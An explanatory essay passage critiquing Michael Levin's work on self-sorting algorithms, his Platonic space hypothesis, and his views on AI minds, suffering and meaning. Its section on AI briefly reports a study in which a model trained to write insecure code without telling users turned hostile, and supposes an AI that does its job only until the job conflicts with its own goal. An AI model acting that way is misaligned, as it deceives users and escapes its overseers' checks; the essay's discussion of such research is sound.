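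Selection sort is a better candidate because its numbers can jump. In an example from the study, a 3 cannot move into the third place because a frozen number is there, so it takes the fourth, and the list becomes less ordered until a 5 and a 6 swap. This looks more like a detour, but under the rules a number already tries one place further right after certain failed moves, and the 3 seems to be doing much the same thing.

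### Why the algorithms cluster

The second surprise came from mixing algorithms. The researchers randomly assigned each number an algotype, the algorithm it would follow, with half following one algorithm and half another. They then measured how often neighbours had the same algotype. This was about 50% at the start, then rose, although no rule refers to algotypes. It returned to about 50% at the end because the final order depends only on the numbers.

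The 50% baseline makes the effect look larger than it is. As a control, the researchers ran rows in which the two algotypes were only labels for the same algorithm. These rows also peaked above 50%, because the highest point of a fluctuating figure lies above its average.

| Mix | Peak with labels only | Peak with two algorithms | Peak with repeated numbers allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bubble and selection | 65% | 72% | 69% |
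| Bubble and insertion | 61% | 65% | 63% |
| Selection and insertion | 57% | 69% | 71% |

So real mixing added between 4 and 12 percentage points. For the last column, the researchers used only the numbers 1 to 10, with ten copies of each. The fives still had to come after the fours, but a five of one algotype could now stay beside another five of the same algotype. Levin told Fridman that "the clustering gets bigger" and that the numbers cluster as much as they are allowed to. But peak clustering hardly changed, and it was slightly lower in two of the three mixes. The clusters did now last to the end in both mixes that included selection sort. In the mix of bubble and insertion sort, clustering peaked 13% of the way through.

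One would expect this clustering if the algorithms simply move numbers at different speeds. A row that used only selection sort needed about 1,100 swaps, compared with roughly 2,450 for bubble sort and 2,480 for insertion sort. Selection-sort numbers reach their part of the row early and end up next to each other while the others are still moving. Fast runners in a marathon end up together for the same reason, without checking anyone's pace. The slower numbers break up the clusters when they arrive, unless the numbers are equal, because no rule swaps equal numbers.

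Zhang and colleagues proposed this explanation themselves and concluded that it could account for the result. It does not explain the small early effect in the mix of bubble sort and insertion sort, whose totals are nearly the same. But insertion-sort numbers don't move until everything on their left is in order, while bubble-sort numbers can move immediately, so the two probably differ in speed early on.

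Levin calls the clustering an intrinsic motivation, meaning something a system regularly does although its rules neither require nor forbid it. He says the programmers forced the numbers to sort, but the numbers "want" to cluster. Yet the rules, the starting row and the order in which the numbers take their turns together determine every position at every moment, so they do require the clustering, even though no rule states it. Zhang and colleagues accept that everything that happens follows from the rules.

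Without that distinction, the definition covers any regular side effect, including the bunching of marathon runners. Levin's own barrier test is stricter. Researchers could adjust the algorithms so that both move numbers at the same speed, scatter the clusters halfway through a run, and see whether the clusters form again. Allowing repeated numbers isn't a barrier test, because it removes an obstacle rather than adding one.

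He also says that the clustering was free, since the algorithms' steps only sort the numbers, and he suspects that people could get "free compute" this way. Nobody wrote extra instructions for the clustering, but a mix of bubble and selection sort needed about 1,740 swaps, 59% more than selection sort alone. And when selection-sort numbers move themselves, they need 11 times as many swaps as in the ordinary version, where no mixing is possible. The clusters are therefore free only to someone who would have run this kind of sort anyway. To show free computation, someone would have to find a problem that the clusters solve, then compare the total number of steps with that of the best ordinary program that both sorts the numbers and solves the problem.

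Brett Hall, who hosts the podcast TokCast, has a broader objection. *Has anyone critically examined Michael Levin's sorting algorithm claims?*, a March 2026 forum post by the pseudonymous vladiim, reports his argument that once the numbers move themselves, Levin is studying a crowd of simple agents rather than the original algorithm. Hall adds, according to the post, that researchers have known for decades that such crowds form patterns. This objection is fair for the clustering, which cannot occur when one program does all the sorting, but it doesn't apply to the dips in order, since the ordinary versions show them too.

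### The argument for a Platonic space

Levin's wider conclusion rests on more than these experiments. He complains that some people think he holds it only because of xenobots. *A short argument on Platonic Space* (Levin, 2026) sets out the steps of his argument so that readers can pick the one they reject. He starts from mathematics, with the number *e*, about 2.718. It follows from very few assumptions, and nobody can choose its value. Changing the physical constants at the Big Bang would not change it.

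Such facts still affect the physical world. Some cicadas emerge every 13 or 17 years, and a common explanation is that predators with shorter cycles then rarely coincide with them. A 12-year cicada would meet predators that appear every two, three, four or six years. On this account, 13 and 17 are special because they are prime, which is a fact of mathematics rather than biology. Evolution also gets some things without searching for them. If the fittest shape were a particular triangle, evolution would have to find only two of the angles, because those two determine the third.

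Levin extends the argument to biology with new bodies such as anthrobots, which have specific abilities that no history of selection produced. People usually call such abilities emergent, but he says that word "often just means I didn't see it coming". He thinks scientists can either record each surprise in a "big book of emergence" and live with a random collection, or assume, as many mathematicians do about their own subject, that the patterns belong to an ordered space that they can map.

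Levin defines the Platonic space as a structured, non-physical space of patterns in *Symposium on the Platonic Space* (Levin, 2025). The simpler patterns are mathematical facts, while others are more active, and he thinks some of these are kinds of minds. He sees cells, embryos, robots and brains as interfaces through which the patterns enter the physical world, so that a mind relates to a brain as mathematics relates to physics. He called these thoughts "speculative, very much in flux" in *Platonic space* (Levin, 2025), but by September 2026 they were formal hypotheses in a journal article, *Ingressing Minds* (Levin, 2026). He doesn't follow Plato closely, and suspects that the space itself may change or even compute.

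Levin's idea is sometimes confused with the "Platonic representation hypothesis" in machine learning, which has a similar name. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that different AI models, including models of images and models of text, come to represent the similarities between things in increasingly similar ways. They think this happens because the models learn from data about one shared world. Levin regards this as another field moving towards his own view, but the hypothesis could be true without any non-physical space, because the shared world can be the ordinary physical one.

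### Could a non-physical pattern do anything?

Descartes faced this objection in the seventeenth century when he proposed that a non-physical mind moves the body. If the brain obeys physical laws, it is hard to see what is left for such a mind to do. Levin answers that physics had the same problem long before anyone thought about brains, because the number *e* already shaped what could happen in Newton's universe. In *discussion 1 with katrina schleisman and david burke*, he responds to people who call his talks on the subject "woo" by saying that the accepted facts of number theory are at least as strange.

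Levin's comparison with mathematics supports less than he needs it to. Drawing two angles of a triangle on a flat sheet already fixes the third, without any outside cause. Mathematical facts limit what can happen but exert no force, whereas a mind in Levin's sense is supposed to be active. Either it changes what neurons do, in which case careful measurement could find a departure from known physics, or it changes nothing and the physical account is complete at its own level. Levin denies that there are any such departures. He compares a physical account of the brain to describing a mathematical proof as moving air. That description leaves out what matters most, but it doesn't follow that the proof is a separate cause acting on the air.

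Minds also lack the property that made mathematics look non-physical. Nothing that happens in the world can change *e*, but a blow to the head, a glass of wine or a good teacher can change a mind. Levin could say that these change only the interface, but then memories, skills and moods would mostly belong to the interface too, and it isn't clear how much of a mind would be left in the non-physical space.

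Levin says that if the brain is only an interface, there should be cases of normal intelligence with very little brain tissue, and he and a colleague have reviewed reports of such cases. The best-known ones are weaker evidence than they sound. In 2007 Lionel Feuillet and colleagues described in *The Lancet* a French civil servant whose brain had become a thin layer around a large pool of fluid. He had a job and a family, but his IQ was 75, well below average. Around 1980 the paediatrician John Lorber reported a mathematics student with an IQ of 126 and, he said, virtually no brain. Other specialists doubted that the early scans Lorber relied on could show how much tissue was missing. Fluid that builds up slowly can also squeeze the brain into a thin layer without destroying neurons in the same proportion.

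Levin concedes that neuroscience can accommodate these people but objects that it doesn't predict them. His own theory doesn't predict them much better, because he doesn't explain why most people who lose that much tissue are badly affected. It can attribute normal intelligence to the pattern and lost abilities to a damaged interface, so neither outcome counts against it.

### What the space adds

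Fridman asked whether the space of patterns is an actual place or just a very effective model. Levin replied that science only ever has metaphors, and that the question is how good they are. In the *Short argument* he also considers the view that people generate mathematical patterns instead of discovering them. He isn't sure how much of his case this would affect, because researchers would still have to study the space. This makes the research programme easier to accept, but it also means the programme doesn't need the space to be non-physical. A physicist who thinks only matter exists can map which bodies do what, and would expect the map to be orderly because physics is orderly.

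A physicalist also doesn't have to settle for the big book of emergence, because a surprising result can lead to an ordinary explanation. The clustering of algotypes was surprising at first, but differences in speed explained most of it.

Levin told Fridman what would prove him wrong. He said that in about 20 years, researchers will either have a map showing what kind of body to build for a given set of abilities, or will have found the patterns too jumbled to make any progress. He thinks the second outcome is unlikely.

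Levin's colleagues have been hard to persuade. The September 2026 article contradicts the assumptions of both people who see organisms as machines and people who think living things are fundamentally different from machines. Quanta Magazine's *Does Behavior Emerge From Beyond the Physical World?* (2026) quotes Levin as saying that, of all his unpopular positions, this one "has by far generated the most pushback". He apologised to collaborators for any "shrapnel" and said he had placed his bets.

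The bet Levin describes is a little one-sided. Complete failure would count against an ordered space, but a good map would fit his critics' view as well as his. A fairer test would use a new biobot. Before anyone builds it, one team would predict its behaviours from its place on Levin's map, and another would predict them from its cells, cilia and shape.

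## What does Levin say about AI, death and the meaning of life?

Levin expects people to build many new kinds of beings and to have to decide how to treat them long before anyone has a map of possible minds. In the 2022 episode, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, he and Fridman discussed whether people should treat a system as conscious if it appears to be. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Michael Levin*, Levin imagines meeting a being that says how happy it is to meet you. He asks what would decide "whether you get to take it apart" or have to be nice to it. Many people criticize the Turing test, he says, "but what else have we got?"

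Such appearances are much easier to produce now. A language model can say it is happy to meet someone because it learned from people who write such things, whether or not it feels anything. Levin gave speech less weight in 2025, when he told the Lex Fridman Podcast that simple programs should make people wonder about AI, but "not because they talk" or say they have an inner life. He offered no other test of feeling, and the barrier test checks only for goals and problem-solving.

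Levin also said on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2022 that people should take the capacity to suffer seriously. Fridman joked that his own deep questions about a system were whether he could eat it or have sex with it. In 1789 Jeremy Bentham made suffering the test for how to treat animals. People can compare an animal's nerves and cries with their own, but Levin extends the idea to things that have neither. In 2025 he said of the cells in a human body, "I think they suffer when they fail to meet their goals."

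When Levin describes cells as stressed, he means that they are far from a goal state. A thermostat in a cold room is also far from its goal state, and hardly anyone thinks it suffers. If cells did suffer, someone would have to decide how much each cell's suffering counts, because chemotherapy kills huge numbers of them to save one patient. Levin might answer that a cell with tiny goals suffers only a tiny amount. But a broken leg may hurt a mouse as badly as it hurts a person, even though the mouse has much smaller goals.

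Levin says little about what people would owe such beings. He wants his laboratory to develop tools to recognise unfamiliar minds, communicate with them and "ethically relate to them", and he hopes the work will relieve the suffering of all sentient beings. An engineer couldn't work out from these aims whether switching off a machine, or making a thousand copies of it, would wrong anyone.

### Living things and machines

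Levin rejects the simple rule of protecting living things and ignoring machines because he thinks there is no clear line between them. Engineers can replace evolved parts with artificial ones inside a cell, a tissue or a whole body, and the remaining parts keep working with them. He concludes that it is no longer useful to ask whether something is biology or technology. Someone with a pacemaker is certainly no less alive for it, but the parts of a working mixture may still differ in the ways that matter. A wooden leg, for example, can help a person walk but cannot heal.

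He also rejects the argument that AI lacks a body because it has no robot to move around in. Since cells solve problems in spaces other than physical space, he sees no reason to treat movement as the only kind of embodiment. That is a fair reply to people who think a mind has to be able to move. But unlike a cell, a language model doesn't have to find food or keep a body alive, so his reply doesn't answer people who think a mind needs something at stake.

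Another reason is his idea of a Platonic space. He doesn't believe that people create consciousness, "whether we make babies or whether we make robots". He thinks parents and engineers build only the interface, and the mind comes from that space. With advanced AI, he says, people may be drawing on patterns that have never had a body before, and the results will be "extremely surprising". On this view, engineers could build a conscious machine without knowing how consciousness works, just as parents have conscious children without knowing. But the view doesn't provide a way to tell which machines are conscious.

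Some people enjoy what Levin says about the majesty of life until he adds that "machines get it too", and then they send him hate mail because they think he is devaluing life. ACM's *Michael Levin* recommends his 2025 essay for the magazine *Noema*, *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)*. The title fits his remark to Fridman that physics and chemistry are "lenses that we put on the world". Treating a person as a machine helps with some problems, such as replacing a hip, but leaves out most of what a friend would want to know.

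### What AI does unasked

Levin thinks people may be looking for machine minds in the wrong place. Engineers train a language model in a way that forces it to produce language, so he thinks the language "may be a total red herring" and the interesting part would be whatever else the model does that nobody asked for. He gives the example of a child who has to sit in maths class all day, so nobody finds out what else might interest the child.

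Levin says that if sorting algorithms and living things both do things nobody asked for, he would find it very strange if the AI systems in between did not. By November 2025 his group had looked at about five other systems, which he called a small number. The inference is safe for side effects in general, because any complicated program has them. But the clustering in his sorting study was mostly a difference in speed, and finding something similar in a language model wouldn't show that the model wants anything.

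Levin says he doesn't know whether a model's unasked-for behaviour has anything to do with language. In animals, he thinks evolution links the two. Training can do something similar. In 2017 Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI trained a network only to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, and found that one of its units tracked whether a review was favourable. Nobody had asked for that, but knowing a reviewer's mood helps to predict the text that follows.

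A more worrying experiment followed in 2025, when Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. About a fifth of the model's answers to a set of unrelated questions were then hostile or harmful, for instance that AIs should enslave humans. This didn't happen when the user in the examples had a good reason to want insecure code, such as a class on computer security. So Levin is right that training a system for one task can change what it does elsewhere. But Betley and colleagues noticed the change by reading what the model wrote, so in this case its language was hardly a distraction.

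### Anthrobots and the goals of AI

Researchers in AI alignment try to make the goals of AI systems match what people want. Levin offered them one observation from biology, that anthrobots seemed to help damaged neurons grow back together. This was the first thing his group tested the anthrobots for, and he was pleased that the result was "benevolent and healing", though he said that the next 20 findings might be damaging.

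The observation shows that a surprise can be useful, which people who expect the worst from machines sometimes forget. It doesn't show how often this happens, because the researchers chose a test suited to detecting healing and little else. Anthrobots are also made of human cells, whose ancestors lived for hundreds of millions of years in bodies that had to repair themselves to survive. An AI system has only its training, and the first surprise from the model that learned to write insecure code was unpleasant.

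Levin compares behaviour that nobody asked for to steganography, the practice of hiding a message in the unimportant parts of a picture. A picture of a cat must still look like a cat, and the patterns he describes likewise don't interfere with the main task. If so, someone who checks only whether an AI system does its job will never notice them, which is a good reason to test systems outside their main task. But it would be unwise to assume that the main task will always be unaffected, because a system with a goal of its own might do its job only until the job conflicts with that goal.

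Levin is also working with a company called Softmax on ways to enlarge the goals that AI systems can pursue, just as cells can pursue larger goals once they join into a body. Larger goals aren't necessarily kinder, since ruling everyone on Earth is as large a goal as curing them.

In the 2025 conversation, Levin calls it "an existential step for humanity" to get better at noticing what machines do without being asked. He doesn't say who should do this or how they should respond if they find something dangerous. He and Fridman also leave out much of the usual debate about AI risk, including criminal misuse, how companies should test systems before release, what governments should regulate and what will happen to jobs.

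### AI as a translator

Levin wants AI to help people communicate with minds unlike their own, starting with those inside their bodies. Instead of talking to Siri, he says, a person could ask their liver why they feel terrible today and get an answer about potassium levels.

His model for this is the game of noughts and crosses against the alien who looks for three numbers that add up to 15. A grid known as a magic square translates between the two games:

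| 2 | 7 | 6 |
|---|---|---|
| **9** | **5** | **1** |
| **4** | **3** | **8** |

Suppose the human goes first, and someone with the square passes each move on to the other room.

| Player | What the human sees | What the alien sees |
|---|---|---|
| Human | Centre | Ball 5 |
| Alien | Bottom middle | Ball 3 |
| Human | Bottom right | Ball 8, so the human now needs 2 |
| Alien | Top left | Ball 2, which blocks 5 + 8 + 2 |
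| Human | Top right | Ball 6, so the human now needs 4 or 1 |
| Alien | Bottom left | Ball 4, which blocks 5 + 6 + 4 |
| Human | Middle right, completing a column | Ball 1, making 6 + 1 + 8 = 15 |

The human wins by making two lines that each need one more square, a trick that children learn early. The alien has never heard of a line, but it can't stop this because it can take only one of the two balls that the human needs.

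Levin stresses that the players share only "a thin slice of the world", and neither learns to think like the other. The square works because the two games have the same structure. The grid has eight lines, and eight sets of three different numbers from 1 to 9 add up to 15. The centre square lies on four lines, just as the number 5 belongs to four sets. If the alien wanted a total of 16 instead, there would still be eight sets, but no number would belong to more than three of them. No number could then stand for the centre square, so no translator could make the two games match.

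An AI model could learn which chemical states go with which complaints, and a blood test could check its answer about potassium. But in Levin's example the liver also says that it doesn't feel good, which a blood test can't check. A model trained on human speech would produce such a complaint fluently whether or not the liver felt anything.

In 2022 he described more ordinary work, in which his group had used AI to model how cells behave together and to work out how to change that behaviour. They did this first to repair birth defects of the brain in frogs and then to make melanoma cells behave normally. He said that an AI program could already turn a few words into a picture, but that nobody knew which genes to edit to get a particular knee joint.

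### What to ask a superintelligence

When Fridman asked Levin what he would say first to a superintelligent system, Levin said he would ask, "how much should I even be talking to you?" He compared the situation to a child learning maths whose older sibling gives them the answers. Sometimes the answer is what matters, as with a treatment for cancer. But people who are always given answers miss the process of discovery and what they would have found along the way. Levin doesn't know whether the right balance between being given answers and discovering them is 70/30 or 10/90, so he would ask the system.

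But he would be asking an AI how much to rely on its own advice. If the company that built it earns more when people use it more, he would have good reason to check the answer. To do so, he could give some research groups unlimited access to the AI and others very little, then compare what they discovered over several years. How much to rely on it must also depend on who is asking. A patient who needs a drug this year loses nothing by skipping the failed approaches, but a student who skips them all may never learn to do research.

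Levin's second question to the system would be what he should ask but isn't clever enough to think of. Fridman worried that he wouldn't understand the question it suggested, and would prefer an answer he could follow, such as the number of intelligent alien civilisations in the observable universe. Levin guessed that the system would start counting with the ones in the room.

### Uploading a mind

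Fridman also asked whether people could upload or copy a mind, and Levin called his answer "total conjecture". He suspects that most of a mind is a pattern in the Platonic space, so copying a brain would copy only the interface. But if someone made an exact copy of a person's brain and body somewhere else, as the transporter does in *Star Trek*, he sees no reason why the same pattern wouldn't come through the copy.

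In practice this is hard to tell apart from ordinary copying, because an engineer would have to reproduce the same physical details in either case and the person who stepped out would have the same memories. The difference matters more if the original survives. In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a machine that scans a traveller on Earth and builds a replica on Mars, while the traveller lives on. On Levin's view, one pattern might come through both bodies. But only the replica would know what Mars looks like, so either one mind has two sets of memories or there are now two minds.

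When Fridman asked whether minds come with a feeling of ownership, Levin suspected that they do, because of how living things begin. As a graduate student, he used a needle to scratch the flat disc of cells from which a duck embryo develops. Until the scratches healed, each island of cells organised itself as if it were the only embryo, and he got twins, triplets and quadruplets, joined at the edges. Neither the cells nor their genes had fixed the number of ducks in advance. Levin thinks a self forms as a new being brings its parts under a common goal and works out its boundaries. If he is right, the replica on Mars would have a self as soon as its body began to run itself.

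### Free will, death and meaning

Levin thinks that abstract goals affect the body. When someone gets up in the morning to do research or earn money, sodium, calcium and other ions have to cross the membranes of muscle cells. He says the goals have to "make the chemistry dance". He doesn't think this breaks any physical law, but he says the laws of physics don't determine what people do for their own reasons.

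Levin's claim that physics doesn't determine what people do is doubtful, because he bases it on a comparison with sorting algorithms, whose rules and starting order fix every move. If human freedom is like that, physics does determine what people do, even though no law of physics refers to it. Many philosophers, known as compatibilists, would still call this freedom. They hold that people act freely when they act on their own reasons, whatever caused those reasons.

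It can still be hard to say which actions are a person's own. Levin imagines a defendant who tells the court that he was on drugs, so it wasn't really him. When asked why he took the drugs, he says that was yesterday, and he is a different person today. Levin takes little credit for his own ideas, which he thinks come from somewhere else. He sees his job as being up at 4:30 in the morning, ready to recognise them, and having a laboratory that can test them.

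Levin discusses death through a story about creatures from the Earth's core, who are so dense that everything on the surface looks like thin gas to them. One of them, a scientist, notices little whirlpools in the gas that hold together for a while and seem to be trying to do things. The others reply that patterns in a gas can't be agents, and that no real agent could fall apart after only about 100 years. The whirlpools are people, and Levin argues that if they count as agents despite being brief patterns in a material, other patterns might too.

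Levin believes that minds belong to a non-physical space, but he did not promise Fridman life after death. He said that the universe will eventually "grind us into dust", and compared a human life with the row of numbers that sort themselves. The rules eventually force the numbers into order, but for a while they also form clusters that nobody programmed. People, too, have a short time to do things that matter to them.

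The comparison leaves out the most important part of a mind. Levin himself describes a mind, from the inside, as something that has a perspective and cares how things turn out. The numbers have no perspective or concerns, so their clusters are only a temporary pattern.

His 2022 remarks on the meaning of life start from that inner perspective. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that some people would be dismayed to learn that they are made of cogs, but that he would conclude "wow, cogs can have true cognition". He agreed with Descartes that no explanation of consciousness would alter his primary experience. In his view, someone who learns tomorrow that memories are stored in proteins, or in no physical place at all, will still care about the same people.
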